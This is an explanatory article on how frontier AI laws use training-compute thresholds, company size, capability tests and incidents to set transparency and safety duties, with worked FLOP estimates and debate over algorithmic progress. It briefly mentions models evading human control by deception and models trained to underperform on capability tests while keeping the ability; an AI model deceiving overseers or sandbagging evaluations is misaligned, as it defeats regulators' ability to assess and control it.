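# Training-compute thresholds and transparency duties in frontier AI regulation

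## How a rule decides whom it covers and what they must do

Frontier AI regulation governs the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding agents and research tools. Lawmakers treat these models separately because they fear a few could contribute to mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) lists the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) among the places that had enacted such statutes by 2026.

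All four use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to help decide which models the law covers. Many critics of this measure would rather base the law on transparency, through published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The public debate therefore often treats compute and transparency as alternatives, although a legislature can use both.

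A rule has two separate parts. Its trigger is the fact that brings a model or a company under the rule, and its duty is what those covered must then do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, describes the design problem in nearly these terms, as "which entities must comply with which obligations".

Older laws show that the test for whom a rule covers is separate from the duties it imposes. Two US statutes both use size as the trigger, but their duties have almost nothing in common. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue fall below the enterprise coverage threshold and are exempt from certain record-keeping. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

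### Four kinds of trigger

The think tank Third Way, in *What Are Frontier AI Models*, calls training compute the most common way for laws to define a frontier model. Such laws set a compute threshold, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A FLOP total measures the amount of computation, not its speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI processor, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that pace, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and about ten thousand years to reach the three state laws' threshold of 10^26.

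An entity-based trigger depends on facts about the company, such as revenue, head count or research spending. California uses one alongside its compute threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

A capability trigger depends on what the model can do in tests, such as whether it can find exploitable flaws in software. Product safety law has long worked this way. For example, a toy breaks the rules if a laboratory finds more than 100 parts per million of lead in it, regardless of who made it or how much it cost to make.

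The last kind is an event. Nothing happens under such a rule until something goes wrong, or nearly does, and then the duty begins. Aviation and vaccine safety both rely on reports of this sort. (The California working group sorts thresholds a little differently. Its fourth type is reach, such as the number of users, for which it cites the 45 million monthly users that bring a platform under the strictest part of the EU's Digital Services Act. It deals with incidents in a separate chapter.)

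These facts become known at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for it, and last year's revenue is already in the accounts. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and an incident usually comes later still. The facts also differ in who can check them. Outsiders with access to a model can rerun a capability test, but checking a compute figure may require monitoring the machines the developer used. If only the regulated company can tell whether a rule covers it, the rule may have little effect. The working group illustrates this danger with earlier AI policy in New York.

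A statute can also combine triggers, and joining them with "or" covers more models than joining them with "and". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates this with two versions of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. The May 2024 version applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* one that could be expected to perform as well as such a model in 2024. The final version applied to a model that used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train.

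Compute thresholds also differ in their legal effect. In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer may try to rebut that presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Under the placeholder definition in the reporting rules of President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, a general-purpose model was covered if and only if it crossed 10^26.

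### Four kinds of duty, and the grid

The lightest duty is to publish information, either a safety framework or a transparency report. A safety framework describes how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk, while a transparency report covers a particular model's uses, limitations and test results. The developer may have to publish either one, but it still makes the safety decisions, which outsiders can then judge.

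A duty to report incidents gives the state information, often in confidence. The law must define which events are reportable, what a report must contain, who must file it and who may read it. Whistleblower protection forbids a company to retaliate against people who disclose danger or wrongdoing. Its reach depends on whether it covers contractors and whether the disclosure must concern a breach of law. Duties to test or restrict models interfere most with the developer's own conduct. They may require the developer to run evaluations, secure the model against theft, reduce the risks it finds, or hold the model back.

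Any of the four triggers can go with any of these duties. The rules in the grid are illustrations, though some resemble enacted law.

| Trigger | Publish | Report incidents | Protect whistleblowers | Test or restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute:** a model above 10^26 FLOP | Developer issues a transparency report with the model | Developer tells the state of serious failures of the model | Developer may not punish staff who warn about the model | Developer tests the model for weapons knowledge before release |
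| **Company size:** revenue above $500 million | Company publishes its safety framework | Company reports incidents with any of its models | Company runs an anonymous reporting channel | Company gives outside testers access |
| **Tested capability:** a model can break into networks unaided | Developer publishes the test results | Developer reports known misuse for hacking | Staff may disclose results that managers concealed | Developer limits the model to vetted users |
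| **Event:** a model causes or nearly causes grave harm | Developer publishes an account of what happened | Developer reports within a fixed number of days | Staff who describe the event keep their jobs | Developer suspends access until it has retested the model |

Every pairing of trigger and duty makes sense as a rule, but timing makes some pairings awkward in practice. A duty about how a developer selects its training data can't sensibly depend on a test that nobody can run until training is over. An incident report requires an incident, so a law with an incident duty usually has two triggers in sequence. Compute or revenue determines which developers must monitor for incidents, and an incident then starts the reporting period.

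The enacted laws combine different triggers and duties. The EU Act requires model evaluation, risk mitigation, cybersecurity and incident reporting for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category a model normally enters by crossing the compute threshold. In California, crossing the compute threshold brings a developer under the law, but only large frontier developers must publish a framework, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. That transparency duty therefore depends on company size as well as compute.

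Compute and transparency are real alternatives in two situations. A law may use compute alone, so that a developer whose models stay below the threshold owes nothing, however rich the company or capable the model. Or it may ignore compute and cover developers based on revenue, test results or events. Most serious proposals fall between these two. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, want them as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needs. The required testing would thus provide the evidence of capability that can trigger further duties.

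### How developers count training compute

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that processes text in fragments called tokens. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as instructions with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and the algorithm shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Inference is the use of the finished model to respond to requests, which leaves its parameters unchanged. One response takes very little computation compared with training, but the total over hundreds of millions of users can exceed the amount used in training.

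For most language models, anyone who knows the number of parameters and the number of training tokens can estimate training compute with one multiplication. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, derive it as follows. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, so four. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

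**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta disclosed both inputs. The model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It is nearly four times the EU threshold and less than two-fifths of the state threshold.

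The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the part that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. Erben and colleagues did a detailed calculation for the same model and got 4.06 × 10^25, which differs from the formula's result by about 6 percent.

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means it uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so the compute estimate should count only the parameters active per token. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens, which gives about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

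A second method calculates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed, and the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. At an assumed 40 percent of peak, which is in the middle of the usual range, 3.8 × 10^25 operations would have taken about 67 days. That fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as typical for a leading model. They recommend the hardware method for regulators, partly because it doesn't require developers to reveal a model's design or the size of its dataset.

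The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* accept either method and ask for an estimate accurate to within 30 percent. An error of that size would not change whether Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the threshold, but it could change the result for a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Deciding what to include in the total is harder than doing the multiplication. Published estimates typically include only the final pre-training run. Heim and Koessler argue that regulation should do the same, because the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training and fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent (14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model). The EU Act instead refers to cumulative compute, and the Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes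 to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with another model and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score answers. If it trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation, it may also leave out the training of the larger model.

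The choice makes little difference for Llama 3.1 405B, at least judging by one later project. Erben and colleagues examined Tülu 405B, which other developers built on Meta's model, and estimated that one stage of its additional training used about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original run. They also point out that stages this small can noticeably improve particular skills.

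Those other developers could do this because Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, meaning that Meta published its trained parameters, or weights, for others to download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers send requests to the model. Publishing the weights doesn't change the original training compute, but it moves much of the later activity onto machines that the developer doesn't control. Meta can state how many operations it used in training, but it may have no way of knowing how many people use a downloaded copy or what goes wrong when they do.

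## 2023 to mid-2024: the compute line enters law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold in any government's rules. By the end of August 2024, the European Union had enacted its own threshold and California's legislature had passed a bill with another. Officials in Washington and Sacramento chose 10^26 operations, more than any known model had used at the time. They were setting a threshold for models that companies had not yet built, and much of the reasoning from this period makes sense only with that in mind.

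### A placeholder in an executive order

The order mainly concerned what models could do. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) put duties on companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, public health or safety, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block those uses.

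A definition like that is hard to apply to a model still in training, and the order required reports even from companies that only intended to build one. It therefore directed the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions. Until then, the duties would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequence data, such as DNA.

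A company above either line had to keep the government informed about its current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how well the company protected them. It also had to share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The order, issued under the Defense Production Act, didn't require companies to run such tests. Heim and Koessler thought it would push companies to run them anyway, since a developer with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

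Anyone who acquired or possessed a large enough computing cluster also had to report it, along with its location and total computing power. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A cluster that size could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at 40 percent of full speed. From these reports, the government would have known where a training run above 10^26 operations could take place, even if no developer had declared one.

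The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, and a developer doesn't have to be a large company to reach it. A hundred A100 chips running at their rated speed would take about five weeks. Heim and Koessler weren't sure that a compute threshold makes sense in this field. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, depend more on the quality of their data, and have no well-established relationship between compute and performance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also published by the Institute for Law & AI, adds that regulators may struggle to verify how much of a training set was biological. It cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours, it found tens of thousands of candidates, some predicted to be at least as deadly as known chemical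 agents.

As of July 2024, nobody had officially reported a model above 10^26. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a regulation to implement the reporting duty. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025 and had agencies review what they had done under it. The later federal approach is voluntary. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers would be able to ask the government whether a model they are building counts as a "covered frontier model".

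### A rebuttable presumption in the EU

The EU put its compute threshold into legislation but gave it a softer legal effect. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes the figure as an initial threshold that benchmarks should supplement.

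Under Article 52, the provider, usually the developer, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it, which can be well before training finishes. With the notification, the provider may argue that "exceptionally" the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to prove this, and if its arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the category. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines require the provider to base its case on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

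The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption misses, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. *Annex XIII* requires it to consider compute, which it may infer from the cost, length or energy use of training. It must also consider the number of parameters, the size and quality of the dataset, the types of input and output, and the model's capabilities and reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users there. After designation, a provider must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons. Heim and Koessler expected the compute presumption to matter more than designation in the near term because it was much more concrete.

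The EU and US thresholds differ by a factor of ten because they target different generations of model. Heim and Koessler estimated that the most advanced models in mid-2024 had used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in training. The US threshold covered only the next generation, whose dangers were hardest to predict. The EU threshold also covered the current generation, which would let regulators check developers' assurances that those models lacked dangerous capabilities. Inflection-2 had officially crossed the EU threshold by July 2024, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too.

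A fixed threshold falls behind the frontier as training compute grows. Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, Heim and Koessler read the category as one that moves with the frontier. They put growth in frontier training compute at about fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months. On that trend, a threshold at the frontier in mid-2024 would be a tenth of the frontier by early 2026. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that leaves the statute itself unchanged. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

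### SB 1047 and its heavier duties

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in February 2024, and the California Legislature passed it on 29 August. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the bill drew on concepts from Biden's order. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but attached much heavier duties. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to shut it down fully and promptly, and put in place a written safety and security protocol. The law firm Pillsbury noted that developers would also have had to publish how they planned to test the likelihood of the model causing critical harm, and that the bill would have made them liable. The bill's entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, also lists annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours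 and a regulatory board.

By the time the bill passed, the training compute also had to cost more than $100 million. In 2024 the two conditions were nearly equivalent. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming $1.80 an hour for an H100, which they call rather optimistic. At the same hourly rate but 40 percent of peak speed, the rental comes to about $125 million. They also cite research showing that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If so, a run of 10^26 operations would probably have cost less than $100 million by 2026, and the bill would no longer have covered it. The dollar figure would then have been the effective threshold, and the compute needed to reach it would have risen every year without an amendment.

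Pillsbury observed that the bill would have applied to large models regardless of their potential for harm. The same is true of any law that uses only compute and cost to decide which models it covers, and it matters more when the duties are heavy. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, make the fullest case for compute thresholds from this period, and they list nearly the same advantages.

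The case for compute thresholds depends on the link between compute and capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model is more dangerous if someone misuses it, and more people will rely on it, so its failures matter more.

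None of these links is exact. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, but practical skills can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement, but this may not make much difference to a regulator, since an attack either works or doesn't. The link between capability and risk is even looser, because risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk". If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and their errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5. Such a proxy can separate a model trained with 10^22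 operations from one trained with 10^26, but it is almost useless for comparing two models just above and just below a threshold.

Compute is also a single number that a developer can calculate easily, whereas benchmarks multiply and go out of date. There was no agreed standard for the calculation in 2024, and the EU chose to count more stages of training than Heim and Koessler recommended. They thought the exact method wasn't critical while frontier compute was quadrupling every year. That growth rate supports their view, since an error of 30 percent corresponds to about ten weeks of growth. Such an error is tolerable for a regulator who wants to cover roughly the right generation of models, but it is more worrying for a company whose estimate falls just below the threshold, because its legal duties depend on the result.

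A developer can estimate compute before training starts. This was the advantage that other measures were least able to match, and all three instruments relied on it. The US order covered planned training, the EU Act requires providers to give notice once they know that a model will cross the threshold, and SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training began. With an early estimate, a developer can also protect the model's weights from theft during training. But the estimate predicts only the size of the run. Heim and Koessler considered forecasts of the finished model's abilities still highly unreliable, so a safety protocol written before training has to deal with abilities that nobody has yet observed.

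Outsiders may also be able to check the training-compute figure. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and a regulator could convert those hours into operations without seeing the model's design or training data. Verifying a capability test usually takes much more access. But chip-hours show only how much computation a customer could have done, so a regulator would still have to separate training from inference and failed experiments. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also raises the possibility that developers will split up or outsource their runs, or rent machines in countries with looser rules. Heim and Koessler leave enforcement to further research, including whether regulators should inspect companies. In 2024, no government had shown that it could verify the figure externally.

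They also argue that a compute threshold is harder to evade than a capability test. A developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, which is what the regulator would want anyway, whereas a developer facing a capability test could train the model to do badly on the questions and keep the underlying ability. The argument for compute holds only while methods stay the same. Both works accept that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and that improvements made after the main training run can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, or more. Heim and Koessler class better algorithms as progress, not evasion, but the regulator still misses a capable model if better algorithms let a developer train it below the threshold.

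The last argument is that a high threshold spares universities and start-ups, because training cost rises with compute. How well it protects them depends on where the threshold is set. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run at the US threshold would cost $70 million, but one at the EU threshold would cost only $7 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford even in 2024. The protection also weakens as chips get cheaper. Only two models had used more than 10^23 operations by 2017, but more than 200 had by the time *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared.

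Heim and Koessler also ranked eleven possible measures. They based the ratings on their own judgement and call the result a first pass. "Effective compute" here means training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Known before development | Outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
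| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Compute does worse than capability tests in the first column and better in all the others. Anyone who cares mainly about whether the law covers the right models will give the first column the most weight. Heim and Koessler prefer compute because of the other columns and because of their view of what a threshold is for.

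### A first filter

Heim and Koessler want compute used only as a first filter, so they argue that the more burdensome and harder to reverse a duty is, the more accurate the measure behind it should be. Crossing a compute threshold can therefore oblige a developer to take some precautions, such as securing the model's weights, as long as the developer may drop them if tests find nothing to worry about. But compute alone should not decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs. US environmental regulators do something similar when they check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a full risk assessment.

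Heim and Koessler would also leave compute thresholds out of most AI law. Whether hiring software discriminates depends on how an employer uses it, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

By this standard, the executive order used its threshold well, since nearly everything it required was reporting. The EU Act goes further by requiring providers whose models cross the threshold to reduce systemic risks. Heim and Koessler found this acceptable if providers had a real chance to rebut the presumption and if the codes of practice that spell out the duties varied the safeguards with test results. They didn't assess SB 1047, but it fits their standard less well. They argue that stricter duties call for a higher threshold, and the bill required a shutdown capability and annual audits at the same threshold the order had used for reporting. However, they accepted using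 compute to decide safeguards if the threshold is high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies, and the bill's $100 million condition moved it in that direction.

A compute threshold also needs updating, and it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. As algorithms improve, models just below the threshold become more capable, which is a reason to lower it. But the same improvements, together with cheaper chips, let more small developers build powerful models, and a lower threshold would burden the developers it was supposed to spare. Experience may also show that models just above the threshold are harmless, which would be a reason to raise it. The EU Act requires the Commission to take account of algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency but gives no rule for when these considerations conflict. Heim and Koessler think it leaves out two of the most important considerations: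 better knowledge of which models are dangerous, and changes in how well society can cope with them.

### Would dropping the threshold widen regulation?

After the veto, some commentators took up Newsom's suggestion that lawmakers might look at a system's actual risks regardless of its training compute. In late 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that this would make regulation broader. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is slow and expensive. If regulators can't identify in advance which models are unlikely to have such capabilities, every developer has to test every new model, which only the largest companies can easily afford. The article proposes setting the threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people expected GPT-5 to need. Developers would test every model above it, and regulators would raise it if the tests found nothing dangerous.

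The argument shows that a testing law needs a filter so that it doesn't cover every developer, but compute isn't the only candidate. The article rejects the number of users, the demonstrated impact of a model and the money spent on it, because they track performance less well than compute does and many of them become known only after release. It doesn't consider company size, which a regulator also knows in advance and which would spare start-ups just as reliably. The plan to raise the threshold after a clean set of tests also relies heavily on those tests. Heim and Koessler warn that it's hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, so a clean result may only mean that the testers didn't find it.

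Transformer also addressed the practical objection that developers might hide their training runs by spreading them over many sites. The article called it very unlikely that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. That was reasonable at 2024 prices, but the deterrent weakens as the cost of a run falls.

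The other objection was that training compute might no longer be the main source of capability, as o1, which OpenAI had released that September, seemed to show. The article suggested counting the compute spent on reinforcement learning, or even on inference, or else extending the law to any model with capabilities similar to those above the threshold, as versions of SB 1047 had done. It called this last option "a bit of a fudge". To apply it, somebody would have to assess the capabilities of models below the threshold, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

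## Mid-2024 to 2025: the case that compute measures the wrong thing

Supporters of compute thresholds had always accepted that compute is a crude proxy for risk. Critics argued that the proxy was getting worse, so a fixed statutory threshold would soon miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI developer Cohere, made the fullest case in July 2024 in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (Hooker, 2024). Early the next year, Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers were starting to find new capabilities outside ever-larger pre-training runs, while nearly every law assumed those runs would remain the main source.

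One of Hooker's objections is that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other figure. To justify a threshold, a government would need to predict how much compute produces a dangerous ability, and researchers are bad at such predictions. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other skills have improved erratically, and researchers often fit scaling curves to fewer than 100 models. She had an early example in xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that exceeded the executive order's lower threshold for biological models sixfold without clearly posing more risk than older models. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

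Heim and Koessler's first filter doesn't depend on such a forecast, but it works only while the compute threshold still covers the right generation of models.

### Better algorithms lower the cost of a capability

A developer that finds a better model design, training method or dataset can reach the same capability with fewer operations. This fall in the compute needed is called algorithmic efficiency. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

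**compute needed = original compute ÷ r^t**

Suppose a capability initially requires 10^26 operations. After two years, if the requirement falls threefold a year, it will be about 1.1 × 10^25, barely above the EU threshold and far below the American ones. If it falls sixfold a year, it will be about 2.8 × 10^24, below all of them.

The threefold figure comes largely from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Its paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3 from the falling price of running open-weight models that achieve a given benchmark score, after removing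 the fall in hardware prices. This reflects the cost of using models, so it's only indirect evidence about training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a post that collects such figures, includes a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Other estimates are much further apart. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the gain at about 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from late 2025, gives 16× to 60×. For each score level on a benchmark index, it fits a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. Commenters on the forum LessWrong replied that leaked test questions and tuning for benchmarks inflate this result, though they thought 3× was too low. Anson Ho reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The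 least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and found estimates from 1.1× to 300×. His own best guess is 10×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Cost after two years of a capability that took 10^26 | Time until it costs 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 3.9 × 10^25 | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's central estimate, rounded | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
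| 6-fold | Just above the top of Epoch AI's interval | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 60-fold | Top of MIRI's range | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The estimates vary so much partly because developers rarely disclose their training compute and benchmarks become too easy for new models within a few years, which leaves only a handful of models on each trend line. The estimates also measure different things. A regulator worried about models that a threshold misses needs to know how little compute a later developer needs to match a capability that another has already demonstrated. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the savings came from better algorithms, better data or imitation. This is a reason to take the higher estimates seriously, although a developer can raise a benchmark score without making the model equally good at other tasks.

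Research on the origin of past gains offers a partial reply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By removing important innovations from small models, they could account for less than a factor of 10. From the literature, they estimated that untested innovations added less than another factor of 10. Much of the rest came from changes that help more as training runs grow, above all the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design used in today's language models. In their experiments, the gain was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 is an extrapolation, which Ho calls heroic.

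If this is right, much of the apparent progress came from a single improvement whose benefit grew each year because developers kept using more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the gains would have looked much smaller without that growth in compute. Leading developers have already switched to the Transformer, so the switch can't keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, and a fixed threshold should go out of date more slowly than the historical rates imply. However, the study leaves out better data and post-training, the training that follows pre-training. Ho thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, since capabilities rose in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

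Hooker's evidence came mainly from small open-weight models. On a public leaderboard, the best score for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59 to 77.15 percent in two years. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion. Parameter counts exaggerate the difference in compute, because developers often train small models on more text. Some of her other examples are Cohere's own models. All these models were trained with well under 10^25 operations. In late 2024, Transformer fairly answered that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute.

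That answer has not held up. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

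### Reasoning models move computation into use

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before it answers, and the compute used for this can count toward a training-compute threshold. The finished model also performed better when it had longer to reason about a request, but that computation happens during use, so the threshold excludes it. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024), the policy analyst Dean Ball thought that SB 1047 would probably have covered neither o1-preview nor o1-mini, although the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of frontier models.

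The remedy for the training half of the problem is to count every stage of training, as the EU does. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the final pre-training run looks much weaker after GPT-5. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought as large an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks, so post-training, which Heim and Koessler wanted to leave out, can matter a great deal.

Inference is harder to deal with. A user can have a model answer the same question many times and keep the best answer, let it work step by step, or connect it to a search tool. Hooker credits such techniques with five- to twentyfold gains, a range that supporters of thresholds also accept. With a twentyfold gain, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 10^26. She also points to models that accept very long inputs. A user could include several books or sensitive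 biological data in a request without changing the training compute total.

Caputo considers counting all the compute used in development and deployment. A simple sum would not work. At two operations per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token. A long answer of 100,000 tokens would take about 8 × 10^16 operations, and a thousand such attempts at one problem about 8 × 10^19. That is about one part in 470,000 of the compute Meta used to train the model, so adding it would barely change the total. Inference for all users together would match the training compute after about 47 trillion tokens, but the number of tokens processed depends on how popular the model is. A threshold that captured the capability gained from long answers and repeated attempts would have to measure compute per task, which the user partly controls.

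Caputo's other version would make cloud companies report unusually heavy inference by customers they don't know to be trustworthy. He admits this is more intrusive than watching for large training runs, since somebody has to learn what the computation is for. It would also fail if dangerous uses don't need unusually heavy inference.

Caputo worries more about how the structure of the industry might change. He defines the "pretraining frontier" as the highest level of capability that developers can reach by scaling up pre-training alone. A shortage of text might set this limit. He cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, when leading models already used around 15 trillion. If the leading companies couldn't get past the frontier, others would catch up, and chips would become easier to get as the leaders bought fewer for pre-training. Regulators would then have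 to follow many developers with different methods, instead of a few they already know. Caputo thinks this would hurt the EU more than the wording of its Act suggests. The Commission can't evaluate every general-purpose model, so in practice it needs the compute threshold to decide which ones to examine.

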